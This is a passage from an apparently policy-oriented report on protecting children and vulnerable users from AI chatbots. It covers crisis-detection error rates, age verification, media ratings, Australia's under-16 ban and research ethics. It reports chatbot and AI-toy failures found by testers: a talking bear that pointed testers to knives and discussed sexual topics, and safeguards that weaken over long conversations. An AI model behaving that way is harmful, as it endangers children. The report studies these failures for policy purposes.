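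Predicting who will later die by suicide is far harder than recognizing a crisis that someone has described. Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019) reviewed statistical models that attempt such predictions in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*. In most of the models, no more than 1 percent of the people identified as at risk went on to die by suicide. If a law required providers to find users who might be in danger next month, almost all of the resulting warnings would therefore be false alarms.

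Detectors can also fail when the signs are plain. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media. A tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent's, said that she had cut herself before and wanted to go deeper. After 15 minutes of such conversation, the parent had received no alert. On another account, a tester wrote of needing "to make a plan to end it", and no alert came within 30 minutes.

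The alerts may sometimes have worked. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a post on a personal blog, Brinsa says that two of four linked parent accounts received no warning, which suggests that the other two did. Four accounts are too few to estimate how often ChatGPT misses a crisis. But the messages Fowler quotes were explicit, and a real teenager might be much more guarded.

### The price of a false alarm

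The tolerable number of false alarms depends on how the provider responds to a flag. With 1,350 true flags and 9,985 false ones, an automatic response does more good than harm only if the average benefit to a person in crisis is more than 7.4 times the average harm to a person who isn't.

A reminder about a crisis line easily meets that standard. The novelist loses a few seconds reading it, though it may become irritating if it appears in every chapter. It may also make someone who wanted to talk about a friend's suicide feel dismissed.

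A call to a relative is riskier. The relative learns that the user has been talking to a chatbot about something private, and perhaps what she said. If she is afraid of her husband and he is her emergency contact, the call could put her in danger even if the detection was correct. A call to the 13-year-old's parents might reveal that she is gay. China requires providers to contact a guardian or emergency contact only when there is a threat to life. This should limit such mistakes, but the provider still has to judge whether the threat is real.

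Calling the police can do the most damage. Officers may force their way into a home, take someone to hospital against her will or, in the United States especially, shoot someone who is confused and frightened. Roughly one in five of the people in *The Washington Post*'s database of fatal police shootings showed signs of mental illness. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would contact the authorities if a user under 18 was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach the parents. Facebook said in 2018 that its own detection system had led emergency services to about 3,500 people in a year, but it published no error rate.

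Human review makes a serious response safer. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 percent of the true flags and dismiss 95 percent of the false ones. That leaves 1,215 true flags and about 500 false ones, so 71 percent of the remaining flags would be correct. But for a service with 800 million weekly users, reviewers would have to read flagged conversations from about 9 million people every week, which would take more than 21,000 full-time staff at five minutes per person. They would also be reading the most private things people tell a chatbot, mostly from people who are not in danger.

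A provider should probably set a low cut-off for offering help, which the user can ignore, and a much higher one for anything that involves another person.

### No certificate for memory loss or debt

Age checks work mainly because people outside the protected group can prove they are adults. A programmer can show his passport, and he has a reason to do so. No authority certifies that someone isn't confused or short of money, and few people would apply for such a certificate before asking a chatbot a question.

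A provider could verify that the man with the heart tablets is 80, but would learn little about his memory from that. The Alzheimer's Association estimates that about one in eight Americans aged 75 to 84 has Alzheimer's dementia. If a provider knew everyone's exact age and protected that whole age group, about seven in eight of them would get protection designed for a disease they don't have. Medical records would be more accurate, but they leave out people who have never seen a doctor about their memory. Even with the man's diagnosis, a provider wouldn't know how well he could follow an answer at a given moment, because that may differ between morning and evening.

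A provider might look for signs of vulnerability in the conversation, such as repeated questions. But the programmer also repeats questions when he is distracted, and a couple may share an account. When the man asks about his tablets again, the assistant can reply that he asked an hour ago and said then that he had taken one, without having to decide whether he has dementia. That reply would help anyone who had lost track, provided the assistant's memory was on.

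Financial distress is even harder to detect. A bank can see missed payments, but a chatbot provider knows only what the user mentions. To find out more, the provider would have to buy or infer financial data, which is the profiling that critics of vulnerability tests fear. Even a credit file, which records late bills, would not identify a woman who pays every bill on time by skipping meals, or a man who lost his job this morning. Unlike age, debt also has no agreed threshold for vulnerability, since a $5,000 loan that might ruin one user could be trivial for another.

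### Leaks, and proofs that reveal less

In October 2025, Discord said that attackers who had breached one of its customer-service contractors may have obtained images of government IDs from about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the images to review appeals about age. In July 2025, Tea, an app on which women share information about men they date, exposed about 72,000 images, including about 13,000 selfies and IDs that users had submitted to verify their accounts.

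The Discord leak is especially relevant to AI products. People who appeal are often those the first check got wrong, so every false flag can lead to another document that could be stolen. In the million-user example, wrong guesses about age led 72,000 adults to hand over proof of age. Most companies in the Australian trial deleted facial images after estimating age, but that doesn't protect documents users submit afterwards.

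Some companies were also preparing to keep more data than they needed. According to the trial's preliminary findings, quoted in Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*, they were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age. Behavioral inference carries a different risk because it gives a provider a reason to keep and analyze records of how people use its product. Those records can outlast the company that promised to protect them. Brinsa writes that a bidder in bankruptcy proceedings has offered $10 million for a package that includes the companion app Character.AI and its users' chat histories.

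Supporters of cryptographic proofs reply that nobody can steal a passport image from a chatbot provider that never received one. This is a good answer to the problem of leaks, since the bank already has the programmer's date of birth and the provider learns only that he is an adult. But in the simple version described earlier, he shows every company the same signed result, so the companies could compare records and track him across services. If the bank kept a copy, it could also tell them who he is.

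One solution is for the bank to give him a batch of single-use proofs. Companies could then no longer match his visits with one another, although the bank still could if it kept copies. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, his phone proves mathematically to the provider that it holds a valid signature on a date of birth more than 18 years ago, without showing the signature or the date. Even if the bank and the provider pooled their records, they couldn't connect the proof to him. In July 2025, the European Commission published a blueprint for an age-verification app that would use single-use proofs, with zero-knowledge proofs to follow.

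Proofs of age that reveal so little are easy to lend. A 19-year-old could approve his younger sister's account on his own phone, and the provider would have no name or face to compare. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes a company that ties the proof to one device and uses facial recognition to check that the right person is holding it, without storing the data on its servers. That makes lending harder, but the brother could still unlock the phone and hand it to her.

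Someone also has to check a document first, so people without papers, a recent phone or a bank account may be unable to get a proof. A facial estimate isn't a good substitute, because the Australian testers consider it too uncertain to turn into a reusable credential. Cryptography can only protect a fact that somebody has already certified, so it can't help a provider recognize the woman's crisis or the man's memory loss.

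### Measuring the error rates

An independent laboratory could measure the accuracy of age prediction fairly cheaply. It would recruit volunteers with known dates of birth, let them use a chatbot normally for several weeks, and then compare the provider's classifications with their real ages. About 1,800 minors would be enough to measure a miss rate of 5 percent to within one percentage point. The laboratory should also recruit an equal number of adults between 18 and 24, because providers probably mistake this group for minors most often. It should pay some of the teenagers to try to avoid being classified as minors.

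Regulators may soon have a common way to compare the results. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 27566-3, gives guidance on comparing systems that use documents, estimation and inference, according to McConvey's *Part 3 of international age assurance systems, covering analysis, now in public draft* (2026).

Crisis detection is harder to test. Clinicians can measure false alarms by reading a sample of flagged conversations, but missed crises are among the users who weren't flagged. In the example above, that means 150 people among almost 989,000, or about one in 6,600, so clinicians would have to review about 66,000 users to find ten. A better method would be to ask consenting users to complete a standard clinical questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, compare their answers with the detector's flags, and provide immediate help to anyone who needed it.

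If an age test still caught 95 percent of minors but wrongly flagged only 2 percent of adults, about 16 percent of the people flagged in the million-user example would be adults, instead of almost half. Special duties towards children would then inconvenience far fewer adults. If most crisis flags were still wrong, legislators could still require providers to offer help after any flag, but they shouldn't let police be sent to someone's home because of a flag alone.

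## Do age ratings and age limits change what people are exposed to?

Cinemas and game shops have turned children away for decades, usually after just looking at the customer or an ID card. Their record shows what an age limit can do when ages are fairly easy to check. Australia has since tried an age limit on social media, where checking is much harder, and the first results came out in 2026.

### How films and games get their ratings

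Film and game ratings are audience-based tiers. The raters work from material that the producer has finished, or nearly finished.

| Rating | Who decides | What they examine | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US films (G to NC-17) | A board of parents run by the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body | The whole film | None; cinemas enforce it by choice |
| US boxed games (E to AO) | Trained raters at the Entertainment Software Rating Board, an industry body | The publisher's answers to a questionnaire, and footage of the strongest content | None; shops enforce it by choice |
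| UK films (U to 18) | The British Board of Film Classification | The whole film | Cinemas need a council license that normally requires them to follow it; selling a disc to a child below its age rating is an offence |
| European boxed games (PEGI 3 to 18) | The publisher proposes a rating and independent administrators check it | A questionnaire, footage and the game | Varies by country; in the UK, selling a game rated 12 or above to a younger child is an offence |

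Europe has no common film rating. In France the culture minister issues certificates on the advice of a commission, while Dutch distributors fill in a questionnaire. Many downloadable games also get their ratings from a questionnaire that the developer answers online before anyone else has looked at the game.

American age ratings are only advice, and in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The United States is therefore a useful test of whether ratings work without a law to enforce them.

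### What undercover shoppers could buy

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent children aged 13 to 16 into stores and movie theaters without a parent to see what they could buy. The 2003 round covered 899 theaters and stores in 39 states. The FTC reported that in 2000, 85 percent of the children who tried to buy a game rated M, for players 17 and over, succeeded. That share fell to 69 percent in 2003, 42 percent in 2005 and 13 percent in 2010, and was still 13 percent in 2012.

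Enforcement of age limits improved more slowly for other products. In 2012, 24 percent of the children could buy a ticket to an R-rated film, 30 percent could buy an R-rated DVD, and 47 percent could buy a music CD with a warning about explicit content.

Publicity may explain the improvement, because the FTC published results for each large chain and kept pressing the industry to do better. Fear of fines can't explain it, because the game ratings remained voluntary throughout. Each shop's own routine also mattered a great deal. In 2012, Target refused to sell an M-rated game in all 37 attempts but sold R-rated DVDs to 51 percent of the children who tried, although both ratings set the limit at 17. Small sellers did worse than big ones. In 2005, regional and local shops sold M-rated games to 63 percent of underage shoppers, compared with 35 percent at national chains. If AI companies follow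 the same pattern, the makers of large assistants will come to enforce age limits fairly well, but the makers of small companion apps won't.

A child who is refused a sale may still see the product. Worth and colleagues (2008), in *Exposure of US Adolescents to Extremely Violent Movies*, analyzed a 2003 survey of 6,522 Americans aged 10 to 14. The survey covered 40 very violent films. About an eighth of the children had seen the typical film, and almost half had seen the most popular, *Scary Movie*. Some presumably bought a ticket, but others will have watched at home, with an older brother or their parents. The undercover surveys didn't measure any of this, and their last figures are from a time when many more people bought games in boxes.

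### When a rating stops meaning the same thing

Even if shops enforce ratings perfectly, children may see more violence than before if raters gradually allow more of it. Bushman, Jamieson and colleagues (2013), in *Gun Violence Trends in Movies*, coded 945 popular films released between 1950 and 2012, counting the five-minute segments in which a character fired a gun at someone. In PG-13 films, the rate more than tripled between 1985, just after the rating was introduced, and 2012. By 2012, PG-13 films contained at least as much gun violence as R-rated films. Thompson and Yokota (2004), in *Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films*, found a similar trend between 1992 and 2003.

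The raters may be only part of the explanation. Unaccompanied teenagers can buy tickets to a PG-13 film but not to an R-rated one, so studios have a reason to make action films that just qualify for the lower rating. Counting segments also gives a bloodless shoot-out in a superhero film the same weight as a realistic killing. Some drift is deliberate, too. The British board revises its guidelines every few years after asking the public, and it consulted about 12,000 people for its 2024 revision. Still, the PG-13 label in 2012 would mislead a parent who remembers what it meant in 1985.

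Chatbot ratings could drift in the same way, particularly if raters judged each product against its competitors. If every companion chatbot on sale told children that it missed them, a rater might come to see this as normal. Running every new product through a fixed set of test conversations would at least make the drift visible.

### Does the label attract the people it excludes?

Age ratings can make children want the media they restrict, which psychologists call the *forbidden-fruit effect*. Nije Bijvank, Konijn and colleagues (2009), in *Age and Violent-Content Labels Make Video Games Forbidden Fruits for Youth*, gave 310 Dutch children aged 7 to 17 descriptions of invented games with different labels and asked how much they would like to play each one. The children wanted to play a game more when its label set a minimum age above their own. Bushman and Cantor (2003), in *Media Ratings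 for Violence and Sex*, combined earlier experiments and found that ratings put off children under 8 but attracted those aged 11 and older, especially boys.

These experiments measure how much children want a game, and a child who wants one more may still not get it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 teenagers would buy a game without a label, and that a label raises the number who try to 25. If shops sell to 85 percent of them, as they did in 2000, about 21 get the game, slightly more than without the label. If shops sell to 13 percent, as in 2012, only about 3 get it. The effect is therefore mainly an argument against labels that nobody enforces, such as an "18+" notice on a companion app that accepts any date of birth.

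### Australia's under-16 rule

Since December 10, 2025, ten large platforms in Australia, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram, have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty.

Platforms have restricted millions of accounts under Australia's under-16 social media ban, but many must have been duplicates or accounts that nobody was using. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* gives the total for the first half of December. Only about 2 million Australians are aged 10 to 15, so 4.7 million is more than two accounts for each of them. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that platforms had blocked another 300,000 by March. Meta (2026) counted more than 750,000 removals on Facebook and Instagram by the end of June,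 and iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* puts the company's figure for the first year at 1.5 million.

Surveys of children give a better idea of what changed. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before or around the start of the rule and again about three months later. The share with an account they had used in the past four weeks fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent. The share who had used any of the ten platforms, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 percent.

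About seven in ten of the children who had an account at the start still had one. Of all the children surveyed, 13 percent had lost their accounts, but most of these kept using the platforms without one, and only 3 percent had lost their accounts and stopped using the platforms. Using a platform without an account may still be less harmful than using it with one. One child complained of being able to view only "as a guest, which is limited". A similar rule for chatbots might work the same way, because a child who used an assistant without logging in would usually lose its memory of earlier conversations, one of the features that worry legislators most.

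Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform hadn't asked them to confirm their age, 37 percent said their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18 percent said the age check had got their age wrong. Only 7 percent had used a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. The children could give more than one reason. eSafety blames the platforms, and was by then investigating five of them. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million, which the government plans to double, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

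The survey had no comparison group, and two things may have made the rule look less effective than it was. The children were several months older in the second round, and social media use normally rises with age. Meta had also removed more than 500,000 of its accounts before the rule took effect, so some children may have lost theirs before the first round.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a sudden difference in use at the age limit would probably be due to the law. The estimated difference in daily use, based on the 87 teenagers close enough to the limit, was about 5 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other. The result is compatible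 with almost any effect, so it shouldn't count as evidence that the law failed. The comparison is also weakened because teenagers on either side of 16 share friends, and if the younger ones leave a platform, the older ones may lose interest in it.

The simpler figures in the same study are more encouraging. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 percent among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80 to 89 percent among those 16 and over. If use in the younger group would have risen by as much without the law, the law cut it by 18 percentage points. But use among 12- and 13-year-olds hardly changed, and the participants were mostly volunteers from one state, so this is only weak evidence that the law worked.

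*Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* (Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) found that about 25 percent of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying with the ban after four months, and about 5 percent two months later. Teenagers said they would want two in three of their peers to comply before they did, and they saw those who complied as less popular. With only a quarter complying, few teenagers had that many complying peers, so a further drop was to be expected. In its summary of the study's first version, the Becker Friedman Institute adds that a shop can enforce an age limit on alcohol at the counter, whereas a child can open social media on any device at any hour.

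The rule may work better for children who have never had an account. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) quotes a 13-year-old who thought that "if you didn't have it, you wouldn't really care". In the regulator's survey, the share of children who thought that those without social media were missing out fell from 43 to 36 percent, whereas the forbidden-fruit effect would predict a rise. However, *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* reports that 75 percent of the 10- to 15-year-olds surveyed before the rule began planned to keep using social media anyway, and most of them seem to have done so.

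### Where the children went

Walczak argues that restricting one platform often just moves children's screen time to another. The Australian results partly support this. The share of children using messaging services at least daily rose from 41 to 52 percent, and more of them used Pinterest, which the regulator hadn't listed as covered by the rule. Reddit and the streaming site Kick also gained young users, although the regulator had listed both.

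So far there is little sign that children have turned to AI companions instead of social media, as some people feared. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 23 to 40 percent of children, depending on age group, said they spent less time with AI companions than before the rule, and 8 to 12 percent said they spent more. However, most children had kept their social media, so they had nothing to replace. Australia also began requiring AI companion services to check ages before providing sexual or self-harm material in March 2026, just as the follow-up surveys were starting.

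Among parents whose children had used social media in the past month, the share who didn't know about it also rose, from 23 to 33 percent. They may have assumed that the law had kept their children off social media, or their children may have started hiding their use. The same could happen with chatbots, where it would matter more, because a girl whose parents think she has no AI companion can't easily tell them that one has frightened her.

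### When a companion service shuts minors out

Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It first limited these users to two hours of chat a day, then ended the chats entirely by November 25, but let them keep some storytelling features. The company said minors made up less than a tenth of its users.

Nobody appears to have published an independent count of how many of those teenagers gave up companions, lied about their age or moved to another app. Some of the 11- and 12-year-olds in the French survey regularly used companions despite the usual minimum age of 13, so age limits may not keep children from using them.

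One reason to expect a limit on companions to hold better than a limit on social media is that an AI companion works equally well whether or not a child's classmates have one. A 13-year-old who leaves Instagram loses touch with friends who stay, but she can give up a companion without two-thirds of her classmates quitting first. Pornography sites are similar in this respect, and Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to them in the UK fell by 30 to 50 percent after age checks began. That drop would include adults who refused to be checked and people who used a VPN, so it doesn't measure the change in children's exposure. Some VPN subscriptions rose by more than 1,000 percent.

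A teenager can use an AI companion in private, which frees her from peer pressure but also makes her use harder to detect. Her friends would notice a forbidden Instagram account, while a companion on her phone might go unnoticed for months. She can also replace the companion with one of many similar apps, whereas Instagram is hard to replace because her friends are on it.

### What a chatbot rater would have to test

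Game raters already face part of this problem. They can rate a game's story and graphics but not what other players will say, so the American board has long labelled games with online play "Online Interactions Not Rated by the ESRB". A chatbot's content is nearly all interaction, so a rating with the same exclusion would cover very little of it.

A rater would have to test a chatbot's behavior instead of its content, by holding many conversations with it. Suppose each reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously unsuitable for a child. The chance of at least one such reply is about 1 percent in a homework session of ten replies, but 39 percent over 500 replies, which a lonely child might receive from a companion chatbot in a week or two. The same software could therefore deserve different ratings depending on how much people use it. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant,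 but safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer.

Rare failures also take many tests to rule out. If a rater holds 300 conversations and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the rater would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. A board of parents couldn't read that many, so software would have to simulate the child and a language model would have to judge most of the replies, with people checking a sample.

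The tests should include simulated users of several ages, some of whom mention being lonely or keep asking after a refusal. Some should return after a few days, since a chatbot with memory may behave differently once it has stored earlier conversations. The rater would also have to record the version and settings, and repeat the tests after every major update. A chatbot's rating should expire, unlike a film's, because the chatbot can change after it is rated. California's Adam's Law requires an outside audit every two years, but a company might change its model many times between audits.

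### Existing ratings for chatbots and AI toys

Most parents see the age rating in the app store. Apple bases its ratings on developers' answers to a questionnaire, and since 2025 it has told developers to include AI assistants and chatbots when they report how often sensitive material appears. This system is easy to run and covers every app, but developers of companion apps have to estimate how often such material will appear in conversations that haven't happened yet.

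Common Sense Media publishes risk assessments of AI products, based on tests in which adults pose as children or teenagers. In 2025 it rated social AI companions an "unacceptable" risk for anyone under 18. The test conversations are realistic but limited in number. The organization also campaigns for laws on the products it rates.

AILuminate, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, tests an AI system with about 12,000 hidden prompts and grades it from "poor" to "excellent" by the share of its answers that are unsafe. Companies can't easily prepare for prompts they haven't seen, and anyone can compare the grades. But each prompt is a single message and the grades aren't specific to any age group, so a companion chatbot that slowly made a child dependent on it could still get a good grade.

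Toys should be an easier case, because manufacturers know that children will use them. In November 2025 the consumer group U.S. PIRG reported that Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the company FoloToy, had told testers where to find knives and matches and had discussed sexual topics. PIRG also found that the safeguards of the toys it tested tended to weaken in longer conversations, which a test of single prompts would miss. FoloToy stopped selling the bear, then put it back on sale within weeks after what it described as a safety review. The bear was presumably unchanged physically, so an age label based on a physical inspection would have stayed the same.

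Some legislators would rather keep toys with companion chatbots off the market for now. According to Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, bills for a moratorium had passed both houses in New York and the Senate in California by June 23, 2026, while Maryland's had failed. A moratorium avoids having to rate the toys, but it also keeps anyone from finding out whether a well-tested one would be safe.

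### Evidence that would settle it

Larger Australian surveys will help. eSafety scheduled further rounds for the middle and end of 2026 and for late 2027, and plans to compare children who lost their accounts with those who kept them. That comparison needs care because children who lie to keep an account may differ from those who don't. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate study that will survey young people four times to see whether the rule affects their mental health.

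Neither shows legislators which restriction works. The British government tried three in *Social media restriction pilots*: a limit of 15 minutes a day, a curfew from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., and deleting the apps. The study was small and wasn't designed to measure effects. A randomized version with a few thousand families could test the time limits in Adam's Law before they apply to a whole state.

For chatbots, the best opportunity to measure the effect of such rules comes from American states acting at different times. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Adam's Law follow in July. Public Citizen lists many other states, including Florida and Minnesota, where bills on chatbots and minors failed in 2026. Researchers could survey teenagers in New York and in those states before and after January and compare how their experiences change. If the share of teenagers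 whose chatbot had expressed love for them in the past month fell from 20 to 12 percent in New York and from 20 to 17 percent elsewhere, the law's effect would be about 5 percentage points. To detect an effect of that size reliably, researchers would need about 1,800 teenagers in each group in each round, assuming they surveyed different teenagers each time.

They should also use undercover testers, as the FTC did, with accounts that appear to belong to a 13-year-old in each state. The survey would measure what teenagers encounter and the testers would check whether companies obey the law, so a difference between the two results would show how many teenagers get round it. Comparing 17- and 18-year-olds in New York could also show whether something else had changed in the state at the same time.

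The main threat to this plan is that companies may not make a separate version for New York. If they gave teenagers everywhere the same restricted chatbot, the states would look alike even though the law had changed what teenagers saw in all of them. Researchers could then compare only the periods before and after the change, so they would need to record what teenagers encounter before the end of December 2026.

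## What do protected groups and other adults lose?

An effective age limit keeps children away from a chatbot's benefits as well as its dangers. Medical researchers faced the same problem decades ago, when ethics committees protected children, pregnant women and people with mental illness partly by excluding them from studies. Doctors then had to treat those patients with drugs that researchers had tested on other people.

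### Four categories of research with children

The American rules on research with children date from 1983 and followed several scandals. At Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, researchers had deliberately infected some of the children with hepatitis. Now an institutional review board, a committee that vets studies on human subjects, must decide which of four categories a study falls into, as HHS, the US health department, explains. HHS's *Subpart D — Additional Protections for Children Involved as Subjects in Research* sets out the categories, which amount to this:

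| Risk to the child | Who could benefit | Condition for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal: no more than in daily life or a routine check-up | Nobody in particular | None beyond consent |
| More than minimal | The child in the study | The benefit justifies the risk, and the child has no better alternative |
| Slightly more than minimal | Other children with the same disorder or condition | The knowledge is vitally important |
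| Anything else | Children in general | The study addresses a serious problem, and the health secretary approves it |

In every category, researchers need a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement (*assent*). For the last category, OHRP's *Research Involving Children* describes a slow procedure in which the department's research protection office assembles a panel of experts, invites public comment and makes a recommendation to the secretary.

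A board may therefore let a sick child take a drug with serious side effects if it could help. According to an archived HHS guide, the risk must be "at least as favorable for the child" as other available treatments, so the decision depends on what the child would get otherwise. The chatbot statutes are mostly based on risk alone. New York's twelve features are off limits to a girl with three close friends and to a girl with none, although the second may have nobody else to talk to.

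Federal rules on research with children are stricter when the study doesn't benefit the child. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), such a study must concern the child's own "disorder or condition". Loneliness may not count as one, so a researcher who wanted to give lonely 13-year-olds a deliberately clingy AI companion might need the health secretary's approval. But the rules mainly apply to federally funded research. A company generally needs no approval to test which of two versions of a companion keeps its teenage users talking longer.

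### Drugs that nobody had tested on children

In the 1950s, doctors gave newborn babies the antibiotic chloramphenicol in doses based on older patients. Newborns' livers clear the drug too slowly, so it builds up. In a trial of premature babies at a Los Angeles hospital, Burns, Hodgman and Cass (1959) found that about 60 percent of those given chloramphenicol died, compared with 19 percent of those given no antibiotic. The trial exposed babies to a dangerous drug, but doctors elsewhere were already giving it to newborns without counting the deaths.

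The pediatrician Harry Shirkey called children "therapeutic orphans" in the 1960s because so many drug labels had no information about using the drugs in children. Pregnant women had a similar problem. From 1977 to 1993, the FDA advised companies to keep women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials. The makers of the first COVID-19 vaccines left pregnant women out of their main trials in 2020, and Britain at first advised most of them against vaccination. By October 2021, unvaccinated pregnant women were nearly a fifth of the most critically ill COVID patients in England. Missing trial data was only one reason they were unvaccinated, but it meant their doctors had little evidence to share with them.

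Once a committee classifies a group as vulnerable, the group is often excluded from research by default, according to *Ethical challenges in global health-related stigma research*. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how this exclusion leaves researchers knowing too little about people with mental illness, whom the committees meant to protect.

AI companies could easily repeat this. A company that shuts minors out under Adam's Law has no reason to study how its chatbot affects them. If Australia's experience is any guide, many minors will still use the chatbot, which its maker designed for and tested on adults.

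Since 1997, Congress has given drug companies six more months without generic competition if they study a drug in children at the FDA's request, and since 2003 it has required pediatric studies of many new drugs. A legislature could treat chatbots similarly, for example by requiring less frequent audits of companies that properly test a children's version.

### Vulnerability in layers

The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna thinks committees go wrong when they treat vulnerability as a label. *A queer feminist posthuman framework for bioethics* explains that a fixed label suggests every member of a group is vulnerable by nature, when particular conditions make some of them vulnerable. Luna proposes thinking of vulnerability as layers. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* includes her example of a woman who is vulnerable because her country limits her reproductive rights, not because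 she is a woman. If she is also poor and can't read, she has more layers of vulnerability than a wealthy, educated woman in the same country.

The metaphor of layers is meant to show that vulnerabilities can be addressed one at a time. For example, researchers needn't exclude a potential participant because she can't read. *Ethical Considerations in Research With People From Refugee and Asylum Seeker Backgrounds* suggests offering two or three short sessions about consent.

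Some layers of vulnerability produce others. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* calls these "cascading effects", and Luna would first deal with the layers that cause them. The man with memory loss might manage well while his daughter fills his pill box. If she moves away, he starts asking an assistant about his tablets, and a wrong answer can hurt him.

*Familiar ethical issues amplified* reports an objection from Levine and colleagues, who think the concept of vulnerability becomes less useful when it applies to everyone. Nearly everyone has some layer of vulnerability. Luna can answer that people have different layers, and that a committee need only consider those that matter in the study it is reviewing. Other critics say that "vulnerable" is just a marker for familiar worries about harm and consent. *The concept of 'vulnerability' in research ethics* accepts that this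 may be true but argues that the concept is still useful in practice if reviewers would otherwise overlook those worries.

Legislators have a harder problem with layers than committees do. A committee can ask a researcher who will take part and under what conditions, but a chatbot provider could learn as much about its users only by profiling them. Even in research, some sources of vulnerability, and of resilience, may become clear only after a study has begun, as *Layered vulnerability and researchers' responsibilities* found in a study of Kenyan adolescents born with HIV. Some layers, such as a 13-year-old's age, also can't be removed.

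Luna's idea is therefore probably more useful for designing a chatbot than for defining a legal category. A provider can't give the 13-year-old a trusted adult outside her family, but it can stop its chatbot from encouraging secrecy with any user, without knowing who is isolated. For the man, an assistant that remembers his last question removes a layer of vulnerability, which the children's version would restore because its memory is off.

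### What young people might lose

Homework help is the most obvious benefit a child could lose, and the results of three randomized trials reported in 2026 differ on how much it helps. The best result came from Sierra Leone, where Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led use of its Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and is more than a typical year's progress. Pupils who were already strong gained the most.

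*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that in 18 Tennessee middle schools, Khan Academy with an AI tutor produced small gains, much like those from Khan Academy without one. The pupils seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors at an American university. It found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

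These results suggest that what a child would lose depends on how she uses the tutor. In Sierra Leone a teacher ran the sessions, and a law about companion chatbots at home would probably not have affected them. A pupil who copies answers from the assistant at home may be better off without it. The university students were mostly adults, so their grades are weak evidence about 13-year-olds.

China's Measures avoid part of the problem by excluding learning and education services, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). That works for a dedicated tutoring app but less well for the 13-year-old, who gets help with her algebra and then talks about a falling-out at school in the same conversation. California's two-hour daily limit would seldom interrupt her homework. She would lose much more if the provider decided that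 children weren't worth the trouble and shut them out. A court could also shut them out. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors at all.

An older teenager may lose a relationship that matters to her. Under the draft of China's rules, a guardian could have asked a provider to delete a minor's conversations. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a hypothetical 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years, and whose parent has the whole history erased by email. In medical research she would have some say, because researchers need her assent as well as her parents' permission. The chatbot laws generally give parents the controls without requiring anyone to consult the child. That seems right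 for a 7-year-old, but a 16-year-old has good reason to object.

### Lonely and distressed users

The best evidence that a chatbot can help people in distress is a trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025), *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. It gave 106 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot, and put another 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen more than twice as far among the users as on the waiting list. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which exaggerates the difference. The researchers also monitored the conversations in case someone was in danger, which an ordinary companion app has no staff to do.

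For ordinary AI companions, the evidence is weaker and partly contradictory. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, but they measured this soon after the conversation. Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika found no significant difference after three weeks, so the relief may be real but temporary.

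In *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey covered only people satisfied enough to still be using the app, and nobody can check what would have happened without it. Still, their accounts deserve about as much weight as the lawsuits over chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, and legislatures should consider both.

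None of these studies was about children. Adults are therefore making decisions for the isolated 13-year-old based on evidence about adults, roughly as they did for sick children in the 1960s.

### Older people are adults

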